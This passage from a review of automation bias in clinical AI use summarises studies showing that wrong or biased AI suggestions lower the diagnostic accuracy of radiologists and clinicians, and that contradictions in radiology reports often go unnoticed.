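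Neither the trial's abstract nor its registrations describe the other two errors. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* calls the flawed advice "Recommendations with Hallucinations" and states that trained doctors should be able to identify the errors. The label suggests invented facts more than contradictions, but doesn't rule them out. We therefore can't use the trial to estimate how often doctors notice that an AI's findings and diagnosis conflict.

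Doctors can also follow a wrong conclusion when the evidence against it is in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

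Showing doctors what a model relied on may not help much. Bihorac cites a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of that loss. Written findings are easier to compare with a diagnosis than highlighted areas, so doctors might do better with a reasoning trace.

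Contradictions in radiologists' own reports seem easy to overlook. Warr and colleagues identified later corrections in 7 of 3,000 reports, about 0.2%, while Kim and colleagues confirmed errors in at least 1.4% of the reports they studied. The hospitals and types of scan differ, and Warr and colleagues may not have found every correction, but we would expect such a gap if most of these errors are never corrected. Reviewers can miss contradictions even when they are looking for them. One report in the study by Hartsock and colleagues referred to two different rectal operations as if they were the same one. One radiologist noticed the conflict, but the other radiologist and the system missed it.
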